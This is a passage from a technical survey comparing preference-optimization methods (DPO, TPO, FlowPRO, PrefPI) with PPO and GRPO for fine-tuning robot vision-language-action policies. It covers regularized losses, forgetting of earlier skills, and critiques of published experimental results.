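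They found that the more similarly the model represents the two answers in a pair, the more displacement the pair causes. Removing such pairs protected the refusals better than adding an imitation term to the loss. Robot researchers would find this hard to do, because the mistakes they most want to correct are near misses that look almost the same as successes, such as a plug that misses its socket by four millimetres.

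In a flow-matching policy, the errors on both chunks can rise together. Suppose β = 10 and the reference policy has a flow error of 0.50 on both chunks. After some training, the errors are 0.55 on the chosen chunk and 0.90 on the rejected one. The implicit rewards are

$$r_w = \tfrac{10}{2}(0.50-0.55) = -0.25, \qquad r_l = \tfrac{10}{2}(0.50-0.90) = -2.0 .$$

The gap is 1.75, and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to about 0.16. This is a large improvement in the loss, but the policy has become worse at producing the chosen chunk.

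*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports this in simulated drawer-opening and walking tasks. Under a Diffusion-DPO loss, the policy ranked more and more pairs correctly while its denoising errors on both preferred and rejected segments rose noticeably. The paper points out that the reference policy's errors enter the loss as fixed numbers. These numbers shift the point at which the sigmoid flattens but do not directly limit the trained policy's errors.

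### A loss that also limits the size of the rewards

*FlowPRO* adds two terms to the contrast between the chosen and rejected chunks. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac13\Big[\underbrace{-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)}_{\text{contrast}}+\underbrace{R(r_w)+R(r_l)}_{\text{regularizer}}\Big]+\underbrace{e_\theta(a_w)}_{\text{imitation}},$$

$$R(r)=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(r)+\log\sigma(-r)\big].$$

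The contrast term is ordinary DPO with the surrogate likelihood. The imitation term is the flow error on the chosen chunk, which supervised fine-tuning also minimizes. The regularizer $R$ comes from proximalized preference optimization, a method for language models. $R$ is lowest when the implicit reward is zero and, far from zero in either direction, grows by about half a unit per unit of reward. It therefore penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference on either chunk, regardless of the gap between their rewards.

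The table shows this loss for the example above and for a policy that reaches the same gap by lowering one error and raising the other.

| Errors on chosen and rejected chunk | Contrast | Regularizer | Imitation | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 (start) | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.500 | 1.193 |
| 0.55 and 0.90 | 0.160 | 1.828 | 0.550 | 1.213 |
| 0.325 and 0.675 | 0.160 | 1.572 | 0.325 | 0.902 |

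DPO gives the second and third rows the same loss. The full loss is slightly higher than with no training for the second row and much lower for the third. The gradients also differ. In the second row, the contrast term still pushes the rejected chunk's error up with a weight of 0.15, but the regularizer pulls it down with a weight of 0.38, so the next update reduces the error. The sum of the contrast term and the regularizer has a minimum at rewards of about +0.76 and −0.76. Plain DPO has no minimum on a pair with a fixed label, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards widens.

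The protection depends on β. *FlowPRO* uses 3.5, and at that value the full loss in the second row would be 1.177, slightly below its starting value. The regularizer favors moving the errors in opposite directions and keeps the rewards from growing without limit, but it does not rule out a joint rise in errors.

### Results on four two-armed tasks

The experiments in *FlowPRO* used two base policies, π0 and π0.5, on a two-armed robot. The tasks were putting cosmetics containers into a holder, capping a pen in mid-air, plugging a USB lamp into a power strip, and packing a zipped pencil case. Each method went through three rounds of data collection and training. The researchers trained every policy with three random seeds and ran 100 rollouts per seed.

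DAgger adds the operator's corrections to the demonstrations and trains the policy to imitate the combined data. A second version also uses only imitation, but it draws its batches in the same fixed proportions as the preference method, with most examples coming from the newest corrections.

| Base policy and task | DAgger | DAgger, same batch mix | TPO | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, cosmetics | 88% | 90% | 92% | 99% |
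| π0, pen cap | 83% | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| π0, USB | 80% | 85% | 87% | 92% |
| π0, pencil case | 83% | 89% | 88% | 93% |
| π0.5, cosmetics | 86% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| π0.5, pen cap | 86% | 92% | 93% | 99% |
| π0.5, USB | 82% | 89% | 91% | 95% |
| π0.5, pencil case | 85% | 87% | 90% | 93% |

The full loss beat DAgger by 8 to 15 percentage points and TPO by 3 to 7. Standard deviations across seeds ranged from 1 to 3.4 points, so a single margin of three or four points is weak evidence, but the full loss came first in all eight comparisons. It also produced the fastest policies. With π0, the cosmetics task took an average of 20 seconds, compared with 28 for TPO and 32 for DAgger.

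On average, the batch mix, which does not depend on preferences, accounts for about 5 of the 12 points between DAgger and the full loss. In the first round of the cosmetics task, the operators collected only 40 pairs, compared with 773 demonstrations, so the corrections have little influence when the two sets are merged. The remaining 7 points are a better estimate of what the preference loss added than the full 12.

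The comparison with TPO is harder to interpret because the researchers trained TPO on only part of each correction. A whole trajectory takes so much memory that they had to leave out some of its states. TPO's worse results may come partly from those missing states and partly from giving one label to the whole trajectory.

*Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* applied the same loss to a third base policy and reported similar results. Success on the bottle, pen-cap and USB tasks was 99%, 99% and 98%, compared with 93%, 88% and 86% for DAgger. These results show that the method also works with another network, but they are not independent evidence because the work comes from the same two laboratories, Tencent Robotics X and Futian Laboratory, and uses the same type of robot, nearly the same tasks and the same test procedure. The paper includes neither TPO nor plain DPO, so its results provide no further evidence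 about the regularizer.

### What each term contributes

To isolate the effect of each term, *FlowPRO* trained five versions on the cosmetics task for one round. It tested each with 100 rollouts from starting positions like those in the demonstrations and 100 from areas of the table where no demonstration had placed the objects.

| Loss | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 94% | 91% |
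| Without imitation | 88% | 81% |
| Imitation only (SFT) | 90% | 75% |
| DPO with imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Plain DPO | 13% | 5% |

In the clearest case of over-optimization on a real robot in this literature, plain DPO ruined the policy. The implicit reward on the chosen action chunks fell to around −100 but stayed above the reward on the rejected chunks throughout, so checking whether the policy ranked the pairs correctly would not have revealed the problem.

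The imitation term limits the error on the chosen chunk but not on the rejected one. When DPO was combined with imitation, the reward on chosen chunks stayed high while the reward on rejected chunks kept falling. Success was a few points lower than with imitation alone, though the difference could be due to chance. So the rejected chunks brought no benefit until the regularizer limited how far the policy could move away from them. With this regularizer added, the full loss beat imitation by 16 points from unfamiliar positions (95% interval roughly 6 to 26). Its 4-point lead from familiar positions could be due to chance.

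DPO is probably less dangerous in general than the collapse of plain DPO suggests. Replayed demonstrations and states on the operator's corrected path have the same action chunk as both chosen and rejected, so they contribute no gradient under plain DPO. Plain DPO therefore trained only on states along failed paths, for up to 25,000 steps, with nothing to preserve the policy's behaviour elsewhere. Fewer steps or a different β might have done less damage. In the cloth-folding study by Moletta and colleagues, DPO roughly matched imitation and did not collapse.

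### Forgetting the original conditions

Xia and colleagues measured skill loss directly. They changed one thing in each of three simulated RoboMimic tasks: the position of a stick, the background, or the texture of the blocks. They then fine-tuned OpenVLA on 20 rollouts with human takeovers under the new conditions and 20 demonstrations from the original ones, and tested it under both sets of conditions.

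| Method | New conditions | Original conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 21.3% | 39.3% |
| APO | 28.0% | 45.3% |
| KTO | 24.0% | 39.3% |
| TPO | 19.3% | 35.3% |
| DPO | 14.0% | 33.3% |
| Imitation (DAgger) | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Weighted imitation (Sirius) | 18.7% | 28.0% |

The two imitation methods lost the most on the original tasks, even though their training data included demonstrations of those tasks. Xia and colleagues credit the reference policy with protecting the preference methods, but that can only be part of the explanation, because DPO also has a reference policy and lost 6 points. DPO also got worse under the new conditions, which it had trained on, so forgetting alone does not explain its decline. Its rejected actions were artificial noise, and it may have learned little from them about either set of conditions.

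If each method had 150 attempts, as the percentages suggest, differences of up to about 11 points could be chance. DAgger's loss, TPO's loss and APO's gain relative to the base policy are all within that range. APO's lead of almost 15 points over DAgger is less likely to be chance. The "original tasks" are the same three tasks with the old stick position, background and texture, so the test doesn't measure whether the fine-tuned model still has the many other skills that OpenVLA learned in pretraining.

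A second experiment applied the methods to π0-FAST, the version of π0 that outputs tokens. The base policy succeeded in 68% of attempts at a coffee task and 64% at stacking three blocks. APO raised these rates to 76% and 74%, while imitation left them nearly unchanged at 64% and 66%. TPO lowered them to 48% and 52%. With 50 attempts per task, TPO's average drop of 16 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The tasks do not appear to be changed or unfamiliar, so the policy seems to have got worse at the tasks it was trained on.

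### Why TPO did well in one study and badly in another

TPO beat DAgger on every task in *FlowPRO*, by 4 to 11 points. The most likely reason for the conflict is that the two studies trained with different losses. In *FlowPRO*, "TPO" sums the implicit rewards over each trajectory and uses the sums in the regularized loss described above, along with the imitation term. It therefore has all the safeguards of *FlowPRO*'s own method and differs only in comparing trajectories instead of single states. Xia and colleagues describe no such additions to their loss. These terms mattered enough in the ablation that they could plausibly make a harmful method useful.

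The pairs also differed. In *FlowPRO*, both trajectories start from the same restored scene, so the value of the starting state roughly cancels. Xia and colleagues chose good and bad segments based on when the operator took over, so the two segments in a pair generally start in different states. They attribute TPO's instability to the random sampling of these segments. They also had less preference data per task. The policies differed too, with one study training on tokens and the other on flow errors.

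Other results fit the loss-based explanation, though imperfectly. *STARE-VLA* tested plain TPO on π0.5, and success fell by about three points in both simulators. But in *GRAPE*, plain TPO improved OpenVLA, with pairs ranked by a detailed score and fresh rollouts in each round. Comparing whole trajectories therefore does not seem inherently harmful, but it appears to need either good pairs or extra terms in the loss. Training TPO with and without the regularizer on the same pairs would show how much the extra terms matter.

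### Replaying old data

The simplest protection against skill loss is to keep training on old data. In the first round, *FlowPRO* draws 20% of each batch from the original demonstrations. In later rounds, it draws 15% from the demonstrations and 15% from earlier corrections, so that the policy does not repeat mistakes it has already unlearned. On a replayed demonstration, only the imitation term and the regularizer apply. Both push the policy to improve if it reproduces the demonstration worse than the reference did, but if it already does better, the regularizer slightly restrains it.

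Each round starts with a new reference policy, so this anchor does not limit the total drift. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* attributes the suppression of catastrophic forgetting to gradients that cancel on identical pairs. However, both papers report success only on the tasks being improved, so their results cannot test that claim. The losses of DAgger and Sirius in the study by Xia and colleagues show that including old demonstrations does not guarantee retention.

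### Forward-KL regularization

The KL penalty in DPO's derivation averages over the trained policy's own actions. If the policy stops doing something, those actions drop out of the average and the penalty hardly registers them. Shan and colleagues reverse the two policies, which gives the forward KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi_\theta)=\text{constant}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big].$$

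In the first worked example, the reference policy grasps the mug by the handle with probability 0.4 and by the rim with probability 0.6. If the trained policy uses the handle 99.9% of the time, the usual penalty is 0.91, and it could never exceed 0.92 however rare the rim grasp became. The forward KL is 3.47, and it grows without limit as the probability of a rim grasp approaches zero.

Shan and colleagues compute the forward KL for a diffusion policy by replacing the reference policy's actions with the original training data and the log-probability with the denoising error. This gives the average denoising error on old data, which is the ordinary imitation loss, so forward-KL regularization amounts to replay. In the final version, they move this average inside the sigmoid, alongside the comparison between the two segments, which makes the two terms easier to balance.

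They compared it with the usual reference term and with no regularization, using six simulated tasks: three arm tasks and three walking or running tasks. The figures below are relative changes in success rate for the arm tasks and in average score for the walking or running tasks.

| Task | Forward KL | Usual reference term | No regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | +40% | +22% | −42% |
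| Open a drawer | +47% | +7% | −74% |
| Press a button | +59% | +61% | −100% |
| Two-legged walker | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| One-legged hopper | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| Running "cheetah" | +15% | −45% | −101% |

On the last three tasks, preference training made the policy much worse despite the usual reference term. Only the forward KL kept errors on both kinds of segment close to their original level. This result, from a separate team, supports the diagnosis behind *FlowPRO*, although the remedy is different. The policies read the robot's state directly instead of camera images, and a program supplied the preferences. Each test covered only the trained task, so the table is evidence that the forward KL limits over-optimization, but any benefit for other skills is inferred from the mathematics.

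### Small adapters

Training only a small adapter such as LoRA restricts the form of the change but not its size, and the adapter can still alter the policy's output in every situation. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA with LoRA, apparently throughout, and the imitation methods still lost 9 to 11 points on the original tasks. However, engineers can recover the old policy exactly by removing the adapter, as long as it hasn't been merged into the network.

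### Steering a frozen policy

*PreferenceFlow* goes further and leaves the policy's weights alone during preference learning. It trains a separate network to give each action chunk a score $F$, using a Bradley-Terry loss on human corrections and the policy's own chunks. At run time, the score nudges every denoising step. From the noisy chunk $a_t$, the program first estimates the clean chunk $\hat a = a_t - t\,v$, and then takes the step

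$$a_{t-\delta} = a_t - \delta\,v + \delta\lambda\,\nabla F(\hat a),$$

where $v$ is the frozen policy's velocity, δ the step size and λ the strength of the guidance. Setting λ to zero brings back the original policy.

On four insertion tasks with 200 attempts in total, success rose from 69% to 90.5%. Fine-tuning all the weights to imitate the same corrections gave 84.5%, but its gap from 90.5% could be due to chance. With a fifth of the data, or ten episodes with takeovers per task, success still rose to 78.5%.

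A policy with frozen weights can still be over-optimized at run time, when a score network guides its actions. The network is trained on only a small region of possible actions, and outside that region its gradient can point in any direction. *PreferenceFlow* therefore trains the network with two penalties, one on very steep gradients and one on any gradient near demonstrated actions, where the policy needs no correction. At the same guidance strength, success fell to 15% without the first penalty and to 5% without the second. With neither, the robot was too unstable to test. Weaker guidance restored stability, but without both penalties the policy then did no better than the frozen policy alone.

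A cruder method uses the score without its gradient. The program samples five action chunks from the frozen policy and executes the one with the highest score. This method reached 92%. Because every candidate comes from the policy, a bad score can at worst select one of the policy's poorer actions. The drawback is that the policy must generate five chunks for each decision.

However, the researchers had fine-tuned all of π0.5's weights on 50 demonstrations per task before freezing the policy, so freezing it could not restore any skills lost during fine-tuning. They did not test the robot on other tasks.

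Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, also steer at run time, but they retrain the policy in every round. In their π0.5 experiments they update 13.7% of the parameters, through LoRA and full training of the image encoder. The same network learns from two sets of rollouts. With a special marker in the prompt, it imitates the rollouts the user liked best, and without the marker, it imitates all successful rollouts so far. At run time the program computes both velocities and exaggerates the difference:

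$$v = v_{\text{all}} + w\,(v_{\text{liked}} - v_{\text{all}}), \qquad w = 5 .$$

In idealized form, this multiplies the probability of a behaviour by the $w$-th power of the ratio between its share of the liked rollouts and its share of all rollouts. If high arcs make up 20% of all rollouts and 50% of the liked ones, imitating the liked rollouts gives 50% high arcs, while $w=5$ gives more than 99%. Repeating the cycle can produce behaviour more extreme than any the robot showed at first. On a real arm that carried a cube to a plate, three rounds with 150 labelled rollouts raised the height of the cube's path from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres, and the success rate stayed above 90% for most of training.

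In simulation with π0.5, aggressive steering lowered task success by 20% to 30%, even though the growing set of successful rollouts acts as a form of replay. On a lifting task with a smaller diffusion policy, success fell to about 30%. Rho and colleagues suspected that this policy had too little initial variety, since its detours differed by only about 1%. To test this, they trained two versions of π0.5, each on 100 demonstrations of carrying a bowl at a height of around 15 centimetres. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 centimetres in one set and from 14 to 16 in the other. After steering toward higher paths, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 centimetres and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. The other reached only about 20 centimetres, and its success rate dropped to roughly 50%.

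## Preference optimization compared with task-reward reinforcement learning

Preference optimization trains a policy on judgments of which of two behaviours is better. Task-reward reinforcement learning instead uses a numerical reward, often 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure, and adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the average reward. Two common algorithms for VLAs are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Both need many new rollouts, which are easier to collect in a simulator than on a robot.

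### How PPO trains a VLA

PPO repeats the same cycle many times:

1. The policy attempts the task, usually in many copies of a simulator at once. The program records every image, action and reward, along with the probability the policy gave to each action.
2. A value model estimates $V(s_t)$, the reward the policy can still expect from state $s_t$.
3. The program computes an advantage for each action, meaning how much better things went than the value model expected.
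4. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.
5. The program discards the rollouts and collects new ones with the updated policy.

With a reward $r_t$ at each step, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

The discount γ makes later rewards count less, and λ determines how much of the recorded future the estimate uses. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the next state, and at λ = 1 it uses everything up to the end of the rollout.

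Suppose γ = 1 and λ = 0, and the value is 0.5 as the hand approaches a mug, 0.9 once the hand holds it, and 0.1 after the robot drops it. The grasp has an advantage of +0.4, and the drop has an advantage of −0.8. If this rollout were the rejected one in a pair, TPO would lower the log-probability of both actions.

The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

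where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the rollouts. The clipping removes the incentive to make a good action more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable in one round. For OpenVLA, $\rho_t$ is a ratio between products of seven token probabilities. If each token becomes 3% more probable, the action becomes 23% more probable, which already exceeds the limit at the common setting ε = 0.2.

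PPO is also less affected by luck than TPO. In the earlier example of a wet mug that slips half the time whatever the robot does, the grasp has an advantage of +0.5 when the mug holds and −0.5 when it slips. These advantages average to zero over many rollouts, so on average they do not change the policy. The movements after a slip have an advantage near zero if the value model is accurate, because the expected reward had already fallen before they began. TPO does not estimate expected reward, so it lowers the probability of those movements.

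The value model can be a small network attached to the policy. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) attached a three-layer network to OpenVLA's internal features. Training with this design used 44 gigabytes of GPU memory. A value model with its own copy of the large network used 81 gigabytes and trained 35% more slowly.

### How GRPO replaces the value model

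GRPO runs a group of $G$ rollouts on the same task and compares each rollout's total reward $R^{(i)}$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)}-\mathrm{mean}(R^{(1)},\ldots,R^{(G)})}{\mathrm{std}(R^{(1)},\ldots,R^{(G)})}.$$

This advantage goes into the same clipped objective. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), which presents a training framework for VLAs, describes the benefits as a simpler system and no errors from a poor value model. However, credit assignment is coarser because every action in a rollout gets the same advantage.

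If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 5%, all eight fail about two thirds of the time. A reward for partial progress reduces this problem.

GRPO and TPO are closely related. In a group with one success and one failure, the GRPO advantages are +1 and −1. If the two rollouts have equal length, the first GRPO update points in the same direction as the first TPO update. After that, GRPO discards the pair and collects new rollouts, whereas TPO keeps training on the same pair and compares the current policy with the reference policy.

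This difference matters when a rollout succeeds or fails by chance. If a rollout fails because of a slip, repeated training on a fixed pair that contains it keeps penalizing the sensible movements in that rollout. A single GRPO update may make the same error, but the next rollouts come from the updated policy, so such errors tend to average out.

### What each method needs and uses

| | PPO | GRPO | DPO and TPO |
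|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A reward for each rollout or step | A reward for each rollout | A label for the better behaviour |
| New rollouts | In every round | In every round, several per task | Only if researchers repeat the loop |
| Value model | Yes | No | No |
| Size of the difference | Used | Used, relative to the group's spread | Ignored |
| Credit within a rollout | Varies by step | Usually equal | Equal under TPO, finer with labels for smaller parts |
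| If every attempt fails | Learns only from partial rewards | Learns only from partial rewards | Learns if someone can rank the failures |

The need for new rollouts is the largest practical difference. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, PPO needed about 400,000 simulated steps to overtake their best imitation-trained policy on unseen objects and tables. At OpenVLA's speed of about six actions a second, a single robot would need more than 18 hours of continuous motion to take that many steps, not counting table resets after each attempt. *GRAPE*'s real-robot experiments used 75 rollouts in total.

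The simulator also has to determine whether the robot succeeded. It tracks every object's position, so a short program can check whether the carrot is on the plate. With a real robot, a person or a vision system has to judge every attempt, although labelling one rollout as a success or failure takes no more effort than labelling one preference pair.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO on one pick-and-place task

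Liu and colleagues compared the three algorithms directly. They trained OpenVLA to put an object on a plate with a simulated WidowX arm, varying the object, the table's appearance and the starting positions. The official OpenVLA checkpoint did poorly on this task, so they first fine-tuned it on 140 demonstrations. The policy received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it. They used LoRA adapters of the same size for all methods and ran each experiment with two random seeds.

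The experiments included several versions of GRPO, one of which started all rollouts in a group from the same state. Preference optimization used the TPO loss, with pairs ranked by the task reward.

PPO beat DPO and every version of GRPO. Liu and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO struggled to learn the task. They plotted the results but did not tabulate the final success rates, and with only two seeds it is hard to tell how much each method's results vary between training runs.

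GRPO's advantage estimates may become unstable because each action changes the scene for all later ones. DPO may perform poorly because a sparse reward gives little basis for ranking trajectories, and because the offline data differ from the situations the policy encounters once its behavior changes.

Sparse reward alone cannot explain the result, since PPO learned from the same reward. But PPO kept collecting rollouts and used a value model to spread the reward over individual steps. DPO did neither, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the loss. Liu and colleagues also don't report how many trajectories DPO trained on, so the methods cannot be compared at equal amounts of data.

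Liu and colleagues' test also used only the sparse reward, without the stage costs and the policy's own log-likelihood, which had contributed much of *GRAPE*'s gain. They describe pairs with matching starting states as difficult to obtain, though their simulator could restore a starting state for GRPO. If the DPO pairs began from different starting states, the values of those states did not cancel, and the loss partly favored trajectories with easier starts.

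*GRAPE* also collected new rollouts in each round, but this probably matters less for the comparison. Nearly all of its gain in SimplerEnv came from the first round, and PPO's repeated small updates on new data give much faster feedback than three rounds of preference training.

The comparison therefore shows only that PPO makes better use of a simulator, a sparse reward and plenty of rollouts than a basic form of TPO trained offline does. It leaves open whether PPO would beat a well-built preference method given the same number of rollouts.

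### What PPO gained over imitation

Liu and colleagues also compared PPO with imitation learning on 16,000 demonstrations, the point at which more demonstrations stopped helping. The results below are success rates averaged over three seeds.

| Test condition | Imitation | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Unseen tables | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Unseen objects | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Reworded instructions | 67.2% | 89.1% |
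| Unseen object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Unseen starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The largest gains came when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose or the object moved. The policy trained by trial and error had missed grasps during training and learned to try again. The imitation policy tended to continue as if the grasp had worked, because its demonstrations came from a motion-planning program that rarely, if ever, missed. Human demonstrations that included corrections might have narrowed the gap.

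Liu and colleagues describe PPO and imitation as similar under visual changes because both policies lost a similar share of their success rate. PPO's success rate was still 7 to 16 points higher in all five visual tests. The tests did not include DPO, so they don't show whether preference training would have taught the same recoveries.

### Other comparisons in simulation

PPO does not always rank first. *TGRPO* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) trained OpenVLA separately on each of the ten tasks in LIBERO's object suite. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a reward function for each task that gave more points for later stages. TGRPO then combined an advantage that compared rewards at the same step across rollouts with one that compared whole rollouts.

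The average success rate was 86.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 86.6% after PPO and 91.0% after TGRPO. Using only the whole-rollout advantage, as in ordinary GRPO, gave 86.8%, and using only the step advantage gave 73.6%. PPO and ordinary GRPO therefore barely improved on supervised fine-tuning.

The PPO baseline was probably weak. Chen, Niu and colleagues trained PPO for only 30 episodes per task, at a learning rate 10 to 1,000 times lower than TGRPO's because PPO became unstable at higher rates. They also chose TGRPO's two weights separately for each task and reported the best of several training runs. Even without that selection, with 50 tests per task, chance alone could produce a gain almost as large as TGRPO's 4.6 points over supervised fine-tuning.

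*TGRPO* criticizes *GRAPE* for collecting a large batch of trajectories before training, which leaves a gap between the policy that produced the data and the one being trained. The available results for the two methods are nevertheless almost the same. In a comparison in *PAPO-VLA* (May 2026), GRAPE averages 80% over the four LIBERO suites and TGRPO 81%, compared with 76% for OpenVLA. The 80% matches the figure Zhang and colleagues reported for GRAPE, so it probably comes from their paper and not from a new controlled test.

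PAPO-VLA reached 96%, compared with 91% for OpenVLA-OFT. It is a form of GRPO that gives extra credit to decisive actions. A program first picks out the steps where the robot's movement changes most, favouring rollouts with good outcomes. For each of these steps, it estimates how much reward would be lost if the action were slightly different, and adds a multiple of that loss to the action's advantage. This estimate requires a simulator, because a real robot cannot continue from the same mid-task state both with and without the change.

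RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots with varied lighting, clutter and backgrounds. On 12 of its tasks, PAPO-VLA averaged 64%, compared with 53% for π0 and 38% for OpenVLA-OFT. PAPO-VLA's lead over π0 was largest on the longest tasks, at 16 percentage points. Neither benchmark comparison included a preference method trained from the same starting policy as PAPO-VLA.

The ablation in *PAPO-VLA* leaves unclear how much its reinforcement learning contributed. Removing the extra credit should leave ordinary GRPO, but that version scores 85%, 88%, 79% and 53% on the four LIBERO suites, identical to OpenVLA in the main comparison. Either ordinary GRPO left every score unchanged, or the row is for a model trained without reinforcement learning.

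A newer direct comparison slightly favours DPO. In *CrossVLA*, Liu trained OpenVLA with GRPO on LIBERO's spatial suite and gained two percentage points over supervised fine-tuning. DPO gained six points with one random seed and 2.7 averaged over three. Each seed had only 50 attempts, so even the four-point gap between six and two is a difference of two attempts. Liu acknowledges that the GRPO reward needed more development and does not treat the comparison as fair.

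### Advantage conditioning

Rewards can also improve a policy through imitation. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained π\*0.6 (2025) this way, with a method called RECAP. According to *FlowPRO*, a value model estimates the advantage of each recorded action over several steps. An indicator $I$ is "yes" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "no" otherwise, and the policy learns to imitate all the actions with $I$ as an extra input. At run time, $I$ is always set to "yes".

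Bayes' rule shows why this helps. If $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the distribution of recorded actions for observation $o$, then a policy that has learned the data perfectly will produce

$$\pi(a\mid o,I=1)=\pi(a\mid o)\,\frac{P(I=1\mid o,a)}{P(I=1\mid o)} .$$

Suppose 40% of the recorded grasps are by the handle and 60% by the rim, and the indicator is "yes" for 90% of handle grasps and 30% of rim grasps. The policy conditioned on "yes" takes the handle 67% of the time. Guidance at run time can exaggerate the difference, like the steering in *PrefPI*. A guidance strength of 2 raises the handle's share to 86%.

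Without guidance, this method can raise an action's probability by at most a factor of $1/P(I=1\mid o)$, which is 1.85 here, whereas plain DPO has no such limit. Training also never raises the error on a bad action. The weakness is that the network has to learn the importance of a single extra token among all its other inputs, and the loss doesn't force it to.

### FlowPRO against advantage conditioning

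*FlowPRO* includes its own implementation of a baseline modelled on π\*0.6, without the value model. Demonstrations and the operator's corrections were labelled "yes", and the robot's failed segments were labelled "no". Training omitted the label from 30% of examples to allow guidance at run time.

| Task | π0, conditioning | π0, preference loss | π0.5, conditioning | π0.5, preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
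| Cosmetics | 94% | 99% | 92% | 99% |
| Pen cap | 91% | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| USB plug | 90% | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| Pencil case | 90% | 93% | 88% | 93% |

The preference loss led by 2 to 7 percentage points, matching the range stated in the paper, and by 4.5 on average. Robots trained with it also finished each task one to six seconds sooner. The two-point leads on the USB task are within the variation between seeds, but a pooled test of all eight comparisons gave a p-value of about 0.0001.

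Averaged over the same comparisons, conditioning succeeded in 91.5% of attempts and TPO in 91.3%, about the same. TPO applied the same regularized loss to whole trajectories, so the loss had a clear advantage over conditioning only when it compared individual states. TPO also trained on fewer of the recorded states, which may have lowered its success rate.

The result also doesn't show that *FlowPRO* is better than π\*0.6 itself, because the comparison tests only how best to use a given set of labels. The value model in π\*0.6 can recognize good actions from any source, including the robot's own successful rollouts. In the reimplementation, every "yes" came from a demonstration or a correction and every "no" from the robot, so the indicator partly distinguished whether a person or the robot was in control. The value model might have produced better labels, or worse ones if it was inaccurate.

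### Learning a reward from preferences, then using PPO

Human preferences can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on human comparisons, then used it to fine-tune a diffusion policy with PPO. DPO was designed to replace these two stages with one.

For each preference, a person compared 1,024 pairs of states, such as two positions of the robot's hand. A network learned a reward for individual states from these comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model. The reward for an action sequence was the sum of the rewards for the states it led to.

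PPO can train a diffusion policy without the surrogate likelihood that DPO needs, because the policy's own rollouts include the denoising path that produced each action, and the probability of each step on that path is easy to compute. This requires the denoising steps to be random, so a flow-matching policy that follows a fixed path from noise to action needs added randomness first.

The learned reward covered only the preference and ignored the original task. Chen, Jha and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty that keeps each denoising step close to the original policy:

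$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\psi(\mathbf S_t,\mathbf A_t)\big]-\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\mathbf A_t^{k-1}\mid \mathbf A_t^k,\mathbf S_t)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{pre}}(\mathbf A_t^{k-1}\mid \mathbf A_t^k,\mathbf S_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf S_t$ is the recent observations, $\mathbf A_t^k$ the action sequence at denoising step $k$, and $p_{\text{pre}}$ the original policy. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would reward moving away.)

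The simulation experiments tested three preferences. One was for the robot to stay out of part of the workspace while pushing a T-shaped block, and the other two were for neater stacking.

| Preference | Change in the preferred quality | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out of an area | Now avoids the area | 98% → 90% |
| Stack blocks closer to centre | Final offset 3.9 → 0.9 cm | 88% → 92% |
| Align the blocks' edges | Final angle 33° → 21° | 88% → 96% |

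In *FDPP*, the stacking preferences agreed with the task, since a well-centred block is less likely to fall. Avoiding the penalized area, however, required a detour that lengthened the average attempt from 58 to 120 steps. On the avoidance task, a small KL weight caused a large drop in success, while a large one left the policy almost unchanged. β controls the same trade-off in DPO, but PPO relies more on the reward model generalizing, because the policy keeps reaching states that the preference comparisons didn't cover. The reward in *FDPP* stayed near zero in such states, so they scored higher than the penalized area whether or not they were safe.

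*GRAPE* combines the two approaches by turning numerical scores into preferences. It scores every rollout but keeps only the order, so scores of 2.0 and 1.9 produce the same preference pair as scores of 2.0 and −3.0. If the scores are accurate, this loses information that PPO and GRPO would use, since they respond more strongly to larger gaps. But ignoring the size of the gap protects the policy when only the order is reliable, for example when an automatically written cost function exaggerates some errors.

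### Is DPO on success labels a form of offline reinforcement learning?

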